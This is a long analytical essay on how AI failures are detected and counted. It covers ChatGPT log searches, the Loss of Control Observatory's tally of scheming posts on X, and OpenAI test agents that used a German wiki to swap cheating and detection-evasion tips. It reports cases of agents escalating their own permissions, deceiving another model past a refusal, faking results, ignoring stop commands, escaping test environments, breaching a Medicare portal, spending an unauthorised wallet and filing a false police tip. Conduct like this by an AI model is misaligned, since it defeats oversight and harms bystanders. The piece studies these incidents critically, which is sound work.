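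Searching logs is also a poor way to find a failure that nobody has defined. Software that looks for fraud, for example, will not find delusions. OpenAI has since developed "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognise dangers that become clear only over time, but these cover self-harm and harm to others. A person who spends their savings on an imaginary discovery may fit neither category. People who complain can describe whatever went wrong, whether or not it fits a category.

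### Reading millions of private conversations

Searching logs for signs of mental illness seriously intrudes on users' privacy, so companies try to do much of it without showing staff whole conversations. Anthropic described one such system, Clio, in 2024. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model titles each group. Clio discards groups with too few people, and analysts see descriptions of the rest.

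Researchers from Anthropic and the University of Toronto used a privacy-preserving method to study 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They found severe potential for distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Users rated the riskier conversations more favourably than the others, the same problem OpenAI had with its thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

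Privacy protection makes rare failures harder to find. If a failure occurs in one conversation in a million, a sample of 1.5 million conversations has a 22% chance of containing no examples. Even if the sample contains two or three, a rule that discards small groups would probably hide them, whereas a single complaint could reveal the same failure.

Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, used leaked documents to show that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that some prompts contained sensitive personal information. Tech Times UK reports in *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) that the conversations are anonymised but that OpenAI accepts some private details may remain. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, a separate team reads the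 most disturbing messages but is too small to keep up.

### Do logs make public reports redundant?

There is a reasonable case that OpenAI's chat logs reduce the need for public reports. The logs include people who never complain, record the exact words and the model version, and are unaffected by publicity. Now that OpenAI searches for signs of distress, a few hundred complaints might seem to add little to data on hundreds of millions of people.

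The history of the search is evidence against this view. According to the Times, OpenAI came to understand the problem through the MIT study, the April episode and what users reported by email and online. The company could have searched for delusions earlier, but it needed a reason to look. The next unfamiliar failure will probably present the same difficulty.

Outsiders also cannot check what a company says about its logs. A member of OpenAI's advisory council on well-being told The Observer that the council did not know how the company had arrived at its figure for psychosis and mania. If OpenAI adopted a narrower definition, the figure would fall without any change in users' health. The company also has a commercial interest in heavy use. In October 2025, the month it published its estimates, an internal memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by year's end. This interest is a good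 reason to want an independent check, though it does not make the estimates wrong.

Outside researchers can study some conversations because users can download and share their own. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm, some of them recruited through the Human Line Project. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases. A model labelled most of the messages, and its agreement with human readers was moderate, about as good as the readers' agreement with one another. Because the study included only people who reported harm, it can show what such conversations look like, but not how common they are or how they differ from those of heavy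 users who stayed well.

Other researchers test the models directly. Luke Nicholls, a doctoral researcher at the City University of New York, simulated a user who became steadily more delusional. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro validated the delusions, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 responded safely and became safer as the conversation went on. These results support OpenAI's claim to have improved its models, and they don't depend on the company's logs. Test conversations have to be realistic, however, and *DelusionEval* (2026) argues that existing collections of ordinary chats miss the long, emotional exchanges in which these problems arise.

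Medical records provide a check that doesn't depend on the company or on users' willingness to complain. *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study at a large medical centre in which 61% of the patients whose cases were linked to chatbots were having their first episode of psychosis. Many of them would have had no earlier diagnosis that could have alerted them, their families or the chatbot's developer. Hospitals can confirm that someone is ill and may learn that a chatbot was involved, but they don't know how many of their other patients use chatbots just as much.

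The authorities can demand more information from OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the company had received a subpoena in a multistate investigation of possible harm to users. Without being compelled, OpenAI could let independent researchers run its detection software on a random sample of conversations, with names removed, and publish the definitions and error rates. Outsiders would then know whether the 560,000 figure was roughly right or several times too high.

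## Counting AI incidents that users post on X

OpenAI can search its users' conversations with ChatGPT, but outsiders see only the ones that users choose to share. Many people share them on X, often as screenshots with alarmed comments about what the AI did. The Loss of Control Observatory collects such posts and counts the incidents they describe. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank, runs the observatory with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute.

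The Observatory looks for scheming, which it defines as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning that an AI system works towards something its user or developer does not want and hides it. It also counts "scheming-related" behaviour, which may have only one of these features. An agent might openly ignore an instruction, or lie about having finished a task. These incidents need not involve any harm, so many are near misses.

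### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, describe the method and its results from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. They chose X partly because the Replit deletion had first come to light there. Their software worked in four stages:

1. It searched for posts that mentioned AI, used a word connected with scheming ("deceive", "without permission") or with shock ("holy crap", a skull emoji), and included an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. This produced 3,391,950 posts.
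2. A cheap language model discarded the clearly irrelevant ones, with instructions to keep a post if in doubt. This left 183,420.
3. Claude Opus 4.6 read each remaining post, including any text in the images, and scored it from 0 to 9. Of these posts, 895 scored at least 5.
4. The software grouped posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents.

The score measures how strong and credible the evidence of scheming is. A post with no transcript of what the AI wrote or did should score 0, however dramatic the claim.

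| Score | What the post contains | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Nothing relevant, an ordinary error, or a claim without evidence | Not counted |
| 3–4 | Some evidence, but an innocent explanation remains plausible | Not counted |
| 5 | Clear evidence, but partial, minor or of doubtful credibility | 516 |
| 6 | Strong evidence of behaviour limited in scope or severity | 152 |
| 7 | Strong, verifiable evidence of strategic or covert behaviour | 29 |
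| 8 | As for 7, but more severe or more clearly strategic | 1 |
| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of serious scheming | 0 |

Almost three-quarters of the incidents only just reached the threshold. If CLTR had required a score of 6, it would have counted 182.

The incident that scored 8 involved matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. An AI agent submitted a change to the library's code, and a volunteer maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected it. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and "gatekeeping". Shambaugh described the episode on his own blog, and the agent's owner later published its instructions, which did not call for such a post. Few of the other incidents have this much corroboration.

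The scoring instructions exclude several common kinds of complaint, including ordinary false statements, refusals, political bias, and behaviour that the user deliberately provoked. They also exclude posts from people who seem paranoid or who are role-playing with a "conscious" AI. This filters out a lot of noise, but also posts from people whose delusions a chatbot is reinforcing.

### How duplicates get through

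In February 2026 an AI agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, an AI alignment researcher at Meta, and ignored her commands to stop. The agent was built with OpenClaw, a free program for running AI agents. The Observatory found 112 posts about the incident, and counting each post separately would have recorded one incident as 112.

The software first grouped posts whose summaries used similar words. It then merged groups that named the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days, if their wording overlapped at least slightly. Finally, the researchers reviewed every group of three or more posts. They call this review manual, but they list Claude Opus 4.6 as the software used for it.

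The review corrected some of the software's mistakes. It separated six posts about Claude deleting data, which the software had merged even though they came from different users who had lost different things. But it also split five posts about Replit into five incidents, although they covered only two Replit events. Two of the posts describe the deletion of a database of more than 1,200 executives, which is plainly Jason Lemkin's case from July 2025, three months before the counting period began. Another two describe a later case in which Replit wiped a codebase, and the fifth is a round-up of failures by several companies' agents.

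A few extra incidents make little difference to a total of 698, but the mistake shows that the Observatory dates incidents by when people posted about them. Old events can therefore enter the count after publicity, as they did in the complaints about Toyotas.

### What the check on 52 posts measured

To test the scoring, two experts and nine language models scored the same 52 posts. The researchers measured agreement with a quadratic weighted kappa:

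kappa = 1 − (average squared disagreement ÷ average squared disagreement expected by chance)

The two experts' scores had a kappa of 0.70, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Of the models, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed most with the experts' consensus, with a kappa of 0.77. It was also the most consistent when it scored the same posts three times.

This is good evidence that the model applied the scale correctly, but it doesn't show that the model scores posts better than a person, because the two figures compare different things. The consensus was usually the average of the two experts' scores, which is easier to agree with than one person's score because individual differences partly cancel out. The researchers also used these 52 posts to choose the best of the nine models, which tends to overstate the chosen model's performance.

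Kappa also gives little weight to small scoring errors, even when they change the count. It squares disagreements, so a four-point difference counts 16 times as much as a one-point difference. Scoring a post 5 when it should be a 4 barely affects kappa, but it adds an incident to the total.

The choice of posts is a bigger problem. The researchers picked some that they thought showed each type of behaviour and some that they thought did not. In the real stream, fewer than one in 200 screened posts scored 5 or more, so the model's handling of the huge number of posts without an incident matters most.

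### Half a per cent of a very large number

If the model wrongly passed only 0.3% of the 183,420 screened posts, about 550 of the 895 posts that scored at least 5 would be false reports. Removing duplicates would eliminate few of them, because most would describe unrelated events, so they could make up about 550 of the 698 incidents.

The check on 52 posts cannot rule this out. Even if none of the 52 had contained an incident, a model with a 0.3% error rate would have had an 86% chance of classifying them all correctly. The researchers would have needed to test about 3,000 ordinary posts without an error to show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 0.1%.

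Experts could estimate how many of the 895 high-scoring posts are sound without reading them all, by checking 200 chosen at random. If they accepted 150, then probably between 69% and 81% of the 895 would be sound. The researchers mostly read the posts with the highest scores and those showing behaviours of special interest. This is a sensible way to find striking cases, but it cannot show how many of the 516 incidents at the threshold are real.

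False positives are a better reason to doubt the total than to doubt the increase. The Observatory counted 65 incidents in the first 32 days and 319 in the last 32. A constant error rate of 0.3% would have produced about 93 false reports in the first period alone, which is more than the Observatory counted, so the rate must have been lower then. A lower constant rate would make the true rise steeper, because false reports would make up more of the small early count than of the large later one. To explain the rise away, the error rate itself would have to have risen:

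| Posts wrongly passed, first 32 days | Posts wrongly passed, last 32 days | Genuine incidents, first 32 days | Genuine incidents, last 32 days | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 34 | 266 | 7.8-fold |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 34 | 105 | 3.1-fold |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 34 | 52 | 1.5-fold |

The error rates are invented, but an increase like the one in the last two rows is possible. Over the winter, more people used agents that print a record of each step, so more ordinary mistakes came with a transcript that looked incriminating.

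### More misbehaviour or more agents?

Shaffer Shane and colleagues tried to rule out that incidents rose simply because people were talking more about AI. Incidents rose 4.9-fold between the first and last 32 days, while screened posts rose 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449, and posts expressing any negative reaction to AI rose 1.3-fold.

The average rose from 2.0 incidents a day to 10.0. Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference, since a Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranking of the daily counts, gave a p-value of about 5 in a trillion. A regression over all 152 days estimated growth of 47% a month. Adjusting for the numbers of screened and negative posts lowered the estimate to about 27% a month, or roughly a 2.6-fold rise over four months. General chatter therefore accounts for a good part of the increase but not all of it.

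Comparing incidents with screened posts cancels out the effect of general publicity about AI misbehaviour, much as a disproportionality ratio does. It corrects much less well for the spread of agents, because the screened posts also include jokes and complaints about ordinary chatbots, which cannot take actions such as deleting a database.

For example, suppose 5% of screened posts were about agents in the first period and 15% in the last, and in both periods 4% of the posts about agents described an incident and no other posts did. The Observatory would then have counted 62 incidents in the first period and 321 in the last, which are almost exactly its real figures. Yet in this example the agents behaved no worse in the last period than in the first.

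More people probably began using AI agents from late 2025. OpenClaw came out in November 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic released new coding models that winter. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026. Most of the incidents in the Observatory's 2026 data came from software developers using AI at work, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026). Developers were also early adopters of agents.

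The count could also rise without any increase in bad experiences if people learned over the winter to attach the agent's own record. A user who only describes what happened gets a 0, but one who adds a readable screenshot may get a 5. The comparison would not account for publicity about agents in particular, either. The 112 posts about Summer Yue's emails count as one incident, but they may have prompted other OpenClaw users to describe their own mishaps.

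The researchers acknowledge that wider use, heavier use and changes in reporting could all explain the rise. They also say they have no denominator, so they cannot estimate how prone a model is to scheme.

### July's "doubling" was a return to March

In late August 2026 the Observatory announced that incidents had nearly doubled in a month. They rose from 158 in June to 306 in July, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the announcement. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) also reported more than 300 in July. By 9 August the Observatory had identified 1,664 incidents.

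Dividing the counts by the number of days gives a different impression:

| Period | Incidents | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| 12 October – 12 November 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
| 9 February – 12 March 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
| June 2026 | 158 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 306 | 9.9 |
| 30 days to 7 August 2026 | 338 | 11.3 |

July's count was no worse than late winter's, though it looks alarming beside June's. The record in early August was only about 8% above the previous peak of 10.5 incidents a day in March. If the use of agents had doubled between March and August, incidents per use would have fallen by almost half. Nobody outside the companies knows how much use changed, so the count can't show whether incidents per use rose or fell.

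Publicity may also have contributed to July's rise. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment, which it called "an unprecedented cyber incident", according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's newsletter, *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026). If the daily count began to rise before 21 July, the disclosure cannot have started the rise. The Observatory also says that the spread of AI tools and users' willingness to post affect its statistics. Many headlines omitted this caveat, though InternetUA's Ukrainian report, *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026), included it.

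The Observatory told the press that a growing proportion of incidents were of higher severity. That proportion would be more informative than the total, because growth in users alone would not normally change it. But severity here refers to the degree of deception or misalignment, not to harm, and most of the incidents did no significant harm. The OECD's news monitor nevertheless gave the July rise its own entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), because the coverage described "multiple realized harms". Counts from news-based databases have the same problem, and the editor of the AI Incident Database (2026) warns readers not to treat clusters in its records as frequencies.

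### Fake screenshots

Anyone can fake a chatbot's reply by editing the text of a web page before taking a screenshot. It is even easier to tell a chatbot to confess to a conspiracy and then crop out the instruction. Posts about a sinister AI can attract a large audience, so some people have a reason to fake them.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues told the scoring model to penalise advertising, memes and jokes, to consider whether the evidence was plausible, and to choose the lower score when unsure. These instructions should catch careless fakes, but they will not catch a careful one, because the model is given only the post and a skilled forger will produce the kind of clear, detailed transcript that earns a high score. The same doubt applies to one of the most interesting finds, a screenshot that seems to show Claude trying to deceive a second model that summarises its reasoning. The researchers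 say they cannot verify it.

They consider links to shared conversations much safer to rely on, because the link leads to the chatbot company's own copy. The link does show accurately what was said, but it may not reveal standing instructions that the user gave the chatbot beforehand. Links are also of little use for coding agents, which usually run in a program on the user's computer and don't produce a shared conversation page.

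The researchers also compare their data with the Yellow Card scheme, where individual patients' reports may be unreliable but are useful together. The comparison is fair for spotting something to investigate, but drug regulators can then ask a reporter for more details and look for the side effect in medical records. To protect privacy, the Observatory removes usernames before its staff see a post, and the researchers mention contacting the poster only as a further step for some uses of the data. Asking posters for the full log would expose many fakes, because inventing a consistent record of a long session takes much more work than editing one picture.

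Fake posts would distort the trend only if their frequency changed. That could easily happen after a genuine case goes viral and imitators see the attention it got.

### Scheming or ordinary error?

An agent that deletes files it was told to keep may be pursuing a goal of its own, or it may have misunderstood the instruction or lost track of it in a long session. The researchers told the scoring model to assume an ordinary error when in doubt, but they concede that the boundary between "bad at following instructions" and "pursuing different goals" is blurred.

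The most harmful incidents are among the least convincing examples of scheming. Claude Code ran a command that destroyed a company's entire live infrastructure, including 2.5 years of students' work. A user asked Google's coding agent Antigravity to clear a cache, and it erased a whole drive of photographs and client files. When someone asked for a small sum, an agent managing a cryptocurrency's reserves sent about $270,000 worth of tokens, and the token's price fell by 60%. The researchers say limited ability may explain such cases better than any hidden aim.

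Better examples of scheming tend to involve less damage. Two of them are hard to describe as misunderstandings. In one, Claude Code asked Google's Gemini for a transcript of a video, and Gemini refused. Claude then rewrote its request to claim that the transcript was for people with hearing impairments, and Gemini complied. In the other, a user asked an agent running on the Chinese model Kimi to start Claude Opus. The agent failed to do so and pretended to be Opus for seven hours.

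Some examples depend on what the AI wrote after its user confronted it. One coding agent wrote that it had faked results "so you'd stop being angry". This is weak evidence of a motive, because a model composes such an explanation after the event, and a sycophantic model may admit to whatever its user accuses it of. The researchers similarly warn that the reasoning models write before they act may not reflect what produced the behaviour.

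Critics had already made a broader version of this complaint about laboratory studies. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, many of them at the institute that funds the Observatory, compared research on scheming to early attempts to teach apes language. They thought both fields relied too much on striking anecdotes and were too quick to see human traits in their subjects. Shaffer Shane and colleagues reply that real incidents avoid one fault of the experiments, since nobody designed the situation to provoke bad behaviour. But a post on X is still an anecdote, and people usually share one because the AI seemed to be plotting.

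Replaying a session could show, in some cases, whether an agent made an ordinary error or was scheming. If the agent stops deleting files once the user repeats the instruction, it had probably lost track of the instruction. If it looks for another way to delete them each time and reports that it complied, forgetting is a poor explanation. The distinction matters because ordinary errors should become rarer as models improve, whereas a model that schemes may get better at it.

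The distinction matters less for preventing the next loss of data, because an agent without permission to delete a live database cannot delete it, whatever the reason. But the term "loss of control" makes the incidents sound worse than they were. The researchers use it elsewhere for a system that people could regain control of only at extreme cost or not at all, and they found no such case.

### Did the posts give warning of the laboratory breaches?

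For simple deletions, the posts did come before a serious incident. Between 27 December 2025 and 4 March 2026, six X users separately described Claude deleting data they wanted to keep. In April, an agent running on Claude erased PocketOS's live database. Lemkin's posts had already made the danger public, but the six new cases were evidence that such deletions were still happening, and to unconnected people.

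The breaches that AI companies began to disclose in July 2026 were more serious. OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) describes another case, in which a Claude agent tried to manipulate people during a cybersecurity test that the UK institute had permitted. According to a timeline in Millar's *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (2026), Google said in September that Gemini had hacked three companies' systems in May.

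By 12 March the Observatory had collected posts about agents getting around restrictions. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running in read-only mode, noted the restriction in its reasoning, then gave itself wider permissions and wrote a file. A Gemini agent edited a settings file to gain the same kind of access. After its operator cut off its access to the chat service Discord, another agent took over a second agent's account and kept posting.

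These posts came more than four months before OpenAI's disclosure and at least seven weeks before Google's breach. They may have preceded the behaviour of OpenAI's agents by much less time, because Millar writes that the agents had worked on their escape for several months.

Posts that come before a breach do not necessarily help predict it. With so many agents in use, posts like these would probably have appeared whether or not a breach was coming. If they had a 95% chance of appearing before a breach and a 90% chance of appearing anyway, someone who had thought a breach 20% likely should raise that estimate only to about 21%. A collection of 698 varied incidents will also contain something that resembles almost any later event. Laboratory experiments had already shown models evading oversight, so the posts mainly confirmed that agents did similar things in ordinary use.

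The count fell from about ten incidents a day in March to about five in June, yet Google's breach happened between those dates. An official who used the count to gauge danger would have been wrongly reassured that spring.

The breaches also took place in company tests, where no ordinary user was watching. Matias and Zhang note that after OpenAI's disclosure, other developers soon found similar incidents that they had not previously discovered or disclosed. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what the models can do. Behaviour that an AI system hides from its user cannot appear in the Observatory's data.

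CLTR wants governments to require companies to monitor and report serious incidents. It also wants governments to have emergency powers to restrict an AI service temporarily. The posts support mandatory reporting even if they did not predict anything, because they show that agents evade restrictions in ordinary use but cannot show how often. CLTR could test whether the posts also have predictive value by publishing forecasts based on them, such as the chance that an agent will break into an outside company's systems within six months. It could then compare their accuracy with that of forecasts from people who had not read the posts.

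## AI agents on a German wiki and the outsiders who found them

Company tests have no ordinary users, but an agent with internet access during a test may leave traces on other people's websites. In May and June 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents left traces on DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers that anyone can edit. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents made more than 15,000 edits, using its pages as a message board to trade answers to the research questions OpenAI had set them and tips on how to cheat and avoid detection.

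### The moderator noticed first

Most of the dates for May to July come from *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026), which summarises the report by the researchers who identified the agents.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 May | Agents begin posting lists of links on DseWiki |
| 2 June | A volunteer moderator notices the posts and removes them as spam |
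| 16–22 June | Agents make about 13,000 edits, then stop |
| 1–2 July | A last burst of edits, on a different topic |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models broke into Hugging Face |
| Late August | Outside researchers find the wiki posts |
| 4 September | The researchers publish their report |

During the June surge, the agents created roughly 400 pages a day and the moderator could remove only about 100, according to a summary published by eChai, a network for start-up founders. After five days at those rates, about 1,500 pages remained, and clearing them took up his evenings for another five weeks. The agents detected that he was deleting pages in alphabetical order and made backup copies with names beginning "ZZZ".

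Sources disagree about whether anyone noticed the activity before August. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as undetected until late that month, but *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter, Reuters) says the moderator was already deleting the agents' pages in June. He noticed the posts nine days after they began but took them for spam. No outsider seems to have recognised them as the work of AI agents until late August.

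OpenAI almost certainly knew before the researchers did. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that company officials had learned of the incident weeks before 4 September. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the agents stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI had looked at the wiki. The researchers concluded that staff had probably found the posts and shut the agents down. If so, OpenAI found out about 22 June, 74 days before the public did.

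The agents might also have stopped because their test had ended, but that would not explain the visits. The people running the test may have known in June, and their superiors may have found out only later. In its first public statement about the wiki, OpenAI did not say when it had found out.

News-based catalogues listed the case long after the moderator learned of it. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, is dated 4 September. The entry's AI-written summary dates the start of the activity to May 2023, three years too early.

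### How volunteers found more sites

The researchers were Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and her colleagues Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen. After the Hugging Face breach became public, they looked for other AI agents on the open internet. They asked the Chinese model Kimi K3 what kinds of website such agents might have written on, and its suggestions included early wikis. The researchers could rebuild the DseWiki pages despite the moderator's deletions because the site keeps a history of edits.

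Their report gave other people something specific to search for. Within hours, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the published data to his own AI agent and told it to look for the same odd usernames and phrases elsewhere. He belongs to Swarmchasers, a group of volunteers on Discord. Other investigators found strings of data from DseWiki that had also been left on other sites around the same time, or looked for work on the same obscure questions, such as how common cancer is in Iowa.

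Many of the sites they found were as obscure as DseWiki. Agents had made nearly 30 edits to a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher set up for a high-school course in 2008, according to *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026). Other sites included the personal websites of Polish tech workers, wikis about puzzle games, and link-shortening services run by two universities.

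In *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, Reuters reporters Satter and Seetharaman reviewed the findings of six individuals or groups. One investigator had found at least 10 sites, another 18, and Von Arx's group 23 besides DseWiki. These lists overlap, so adding them would count many sites twice. Reuters could not verify every claim, but all the investigators it spoke to agreed there were more than ten sites.

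Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* is more cautious about the 14 or more sites on the Swarmchasers' list. Most had only a few posts, nobody had independently confirmed much of the material, and the volunteers had not traced most of the sites to any company. OpenAI, the company thought to be responsible, had acknowledged only DseWiki, one of perhaps two dozen sites.

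The evidence that OpenAI's agents also wrote on other sites is indirect. If a long, unusual string appears on DseWiki and a second site in the same week, and the agents wrote it on DseWiki, they probably wrote it on the second site too. A shared username is weaker evidence, because different people can choose the same name. Edits dated before a report of the agents' messages appeared help a great deal, because nobody could have copied the messages from that report.

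A search for one group's usernames and phrases will also miss agents that use different ones, including agents from other companies. Von Arx told Reuters, "We have no idea how much is out there."

Owners of larger sites can do some of this work themselves. On 5 October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that agents it attributed to OpenAI had edited its wikis, attacked a shared note-taking tool and burdened its servers with millions of requests. Januschewsky (2026), in *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia*, stresses that the report came from Wikimedia, not OpenAI. Wikimedia has engineers who watch its servers, but a wiki that had 20 edits in ten years has, at best, one person who checks it occasionally.

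### OpenAI's response and the 19 cases

OpenAI told Reuters before publication that it could not respond properly to a report it had not seen. On 5 September it issued a statement, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. The company said it had considered the wiki incident similar to cases it had already described and a case of misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend. It also said that AI developers had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, and it promised to publish a framework.

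Four people told Reuters that some OpenAI investigators wanted to look more closely at this kind of activity but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI said that claims that its legal team had discouraged an investigation were false. As of 9 September, the company had not contacted Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer in Austria who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis.

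OpenAI published the first six reports under the new framework in September (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By mid-October its disclosure page listed 19 cases. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, found that most had happened in May or June and that OpenAI had not discovered or disclosed them until months later. The four newest all dated from June, and OpenAI had been unaware of three of them until August or September. In one of the four, on 26 June, a model under test paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it, which OpenAI discovered in September.

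These cases are more informative than the volunteers' finds in one respect, because OpenAI could read what each model had written while reasoning, which no bystander could have seen. In its reasoning, the model with the wallet questioned whether it had permission, then decided that the money was "effectively abandoned".

The delays also show that OpenAI kept records of its agents' behaviour for months without recognising what was in them. It has since extended its monitoring to all its evaluation and reinforcement learning runs. Outsiders still cannot calculate a failure rate from the 19 cases, because they do not know how many others the company missed or left unpublished.

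### A Medicare portal and a murder tip

Two other cases from that summer affected public bodies unconnected to the tests. In the first, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and texts tabled in parliament. The breach happened on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs, but did not write to Services Australia, the agency responsible, until 10 September. The company said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records.

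The warning then moved slowly through the government. OpenAI had sent it to an inbox for security tip-offs from the public, and staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. They took until 15 September to confirm the weakness in the portal, and the prime minister's office heard of the breach nine days after the email. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI later accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

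In the second case, Anthropic had told its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to think up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, falsely indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found it in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam and had never reached an investigator. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) relays a report that Anthropic took more than two months to discover what its model had done.

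| Case | Began | Developer found it | Developer told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DseWiki | 24 May | After about 29 days, if staff found the posts on 22 June | Had not contacted the wiki's host after 108 days |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | Within 54 days | After 83 days |
| Philadelphia tip | 18 July | After more than two months | After 81 days |

The commonly quoted figure for Medicare is 84 days, but it counts from a US date to an Australian one.

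DseWiki is the only one of the three sites where an outsider noticed anything before the developer did. The Australian and Philadelphia sites belonged to organisations with far more staff, but neither organisation knew of the event until a company wrote to it. The false tip was a near miss because it could have misled a murder inquiry if someone had believed it. Treating it as spam prevented that harm. Deleting the DseWiki posts as spam was also a reasonable way to protect the site, but people have little reason to ask who sent a message once they have classed it as spam.

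### What a report on 2 June could have changed

The DseWiki moderator had no reason to suspect AI agents on 2 June, because open wikis attract a lot of spam, much of it links. Even if he had suspected agents, he would have had no obvious place to report them.

A report made at his first clean-up would have come two weeks before the surge, 17 days before the Medicare breach and seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. If it had reached the people running the test, and they had stopped the agents, it would have spared him most of the 13,000 edits that followed.

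Preventing the Hugging Face breach would have been much harder. OpenAI says the wiki activity was unrelated to the breach, and the outside researchers also think a different group of agents was involved. Unrelated events can still share a failure mode. In 1974, for example, crews from two airlines misread the same approach to Dulles. Both groups of agents were being tested, and both used an improvised message board to help each other cheat. A report about the wiki could therefore have been a reason to check on other agents, though it would have given little hint that any of them would break into another company's systems.

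OpenAI's conduct later in June is a better guide to how it would have handled such a report. If its staff found the posts around 22 June, the company knew far more than the moderator could have told it. The unauthorised payment still took place four days later, agents returned to the wiki on 1 July, and other agents attacked Hugging Face that month. OpenAI eventually blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation. Doing so in the first half of June might well have prevented the Medicare breach, but there is little sign that one complaint about spam would have persuaded the company to do it.

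Anyone who received a single report of strange links on a wiki would probably have thought it was spam too, but reports of the same peculiar phrases on two unconnected sites would have been harder to dismiss. Von Arx's group eventually counted 24 sites, including DseWiki. If each site's owner had a 10% chance of reporting the posts to the same organisation, the chance of it receiving at least two reports would be about 71%. If each had a 2% chance, it would be about 8%. The 10% and 2% figures are invented, and even 2% may be too high, because many of the sites had only a few posts and some owners may not have checked their sites for years.

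Publicity may have been more effective than a private complaint. OpenAI promised its disclosure framework the day after the researchers published, although Congress was already pressuring the company over the Hugging Face breach.

### From test agents to public products

The wiki case cannot show how often AI products misbehave. The researchers could not tell whether OpenAI was training or evaluating the agents, according to The Rundown AI's *Earlier OpenAI agent swarm raises fresh safety and disclosure questions*. Either way, no customer had asked for the work. The agent that breached the Medicare portal also lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The Philadelphia case is somewhat closer to ordinary use because Anthropic sells Claude Haiku 4.5, but Anthropic had given the model an unusual task.

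The case is more relevant to the position of bystanders. An agent working for a paying customer can also edit a wiki or fill in a police form, and the people who run the site will have no more information than the DseWiki moderator had. The customer may notice the mistake and stop the agent, which can't happen in a test that nobody is watching. But bystanders then need to identify the customer as well as the developer, since the customer gave the agent its instructions and access.

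### Working out whose agent it is

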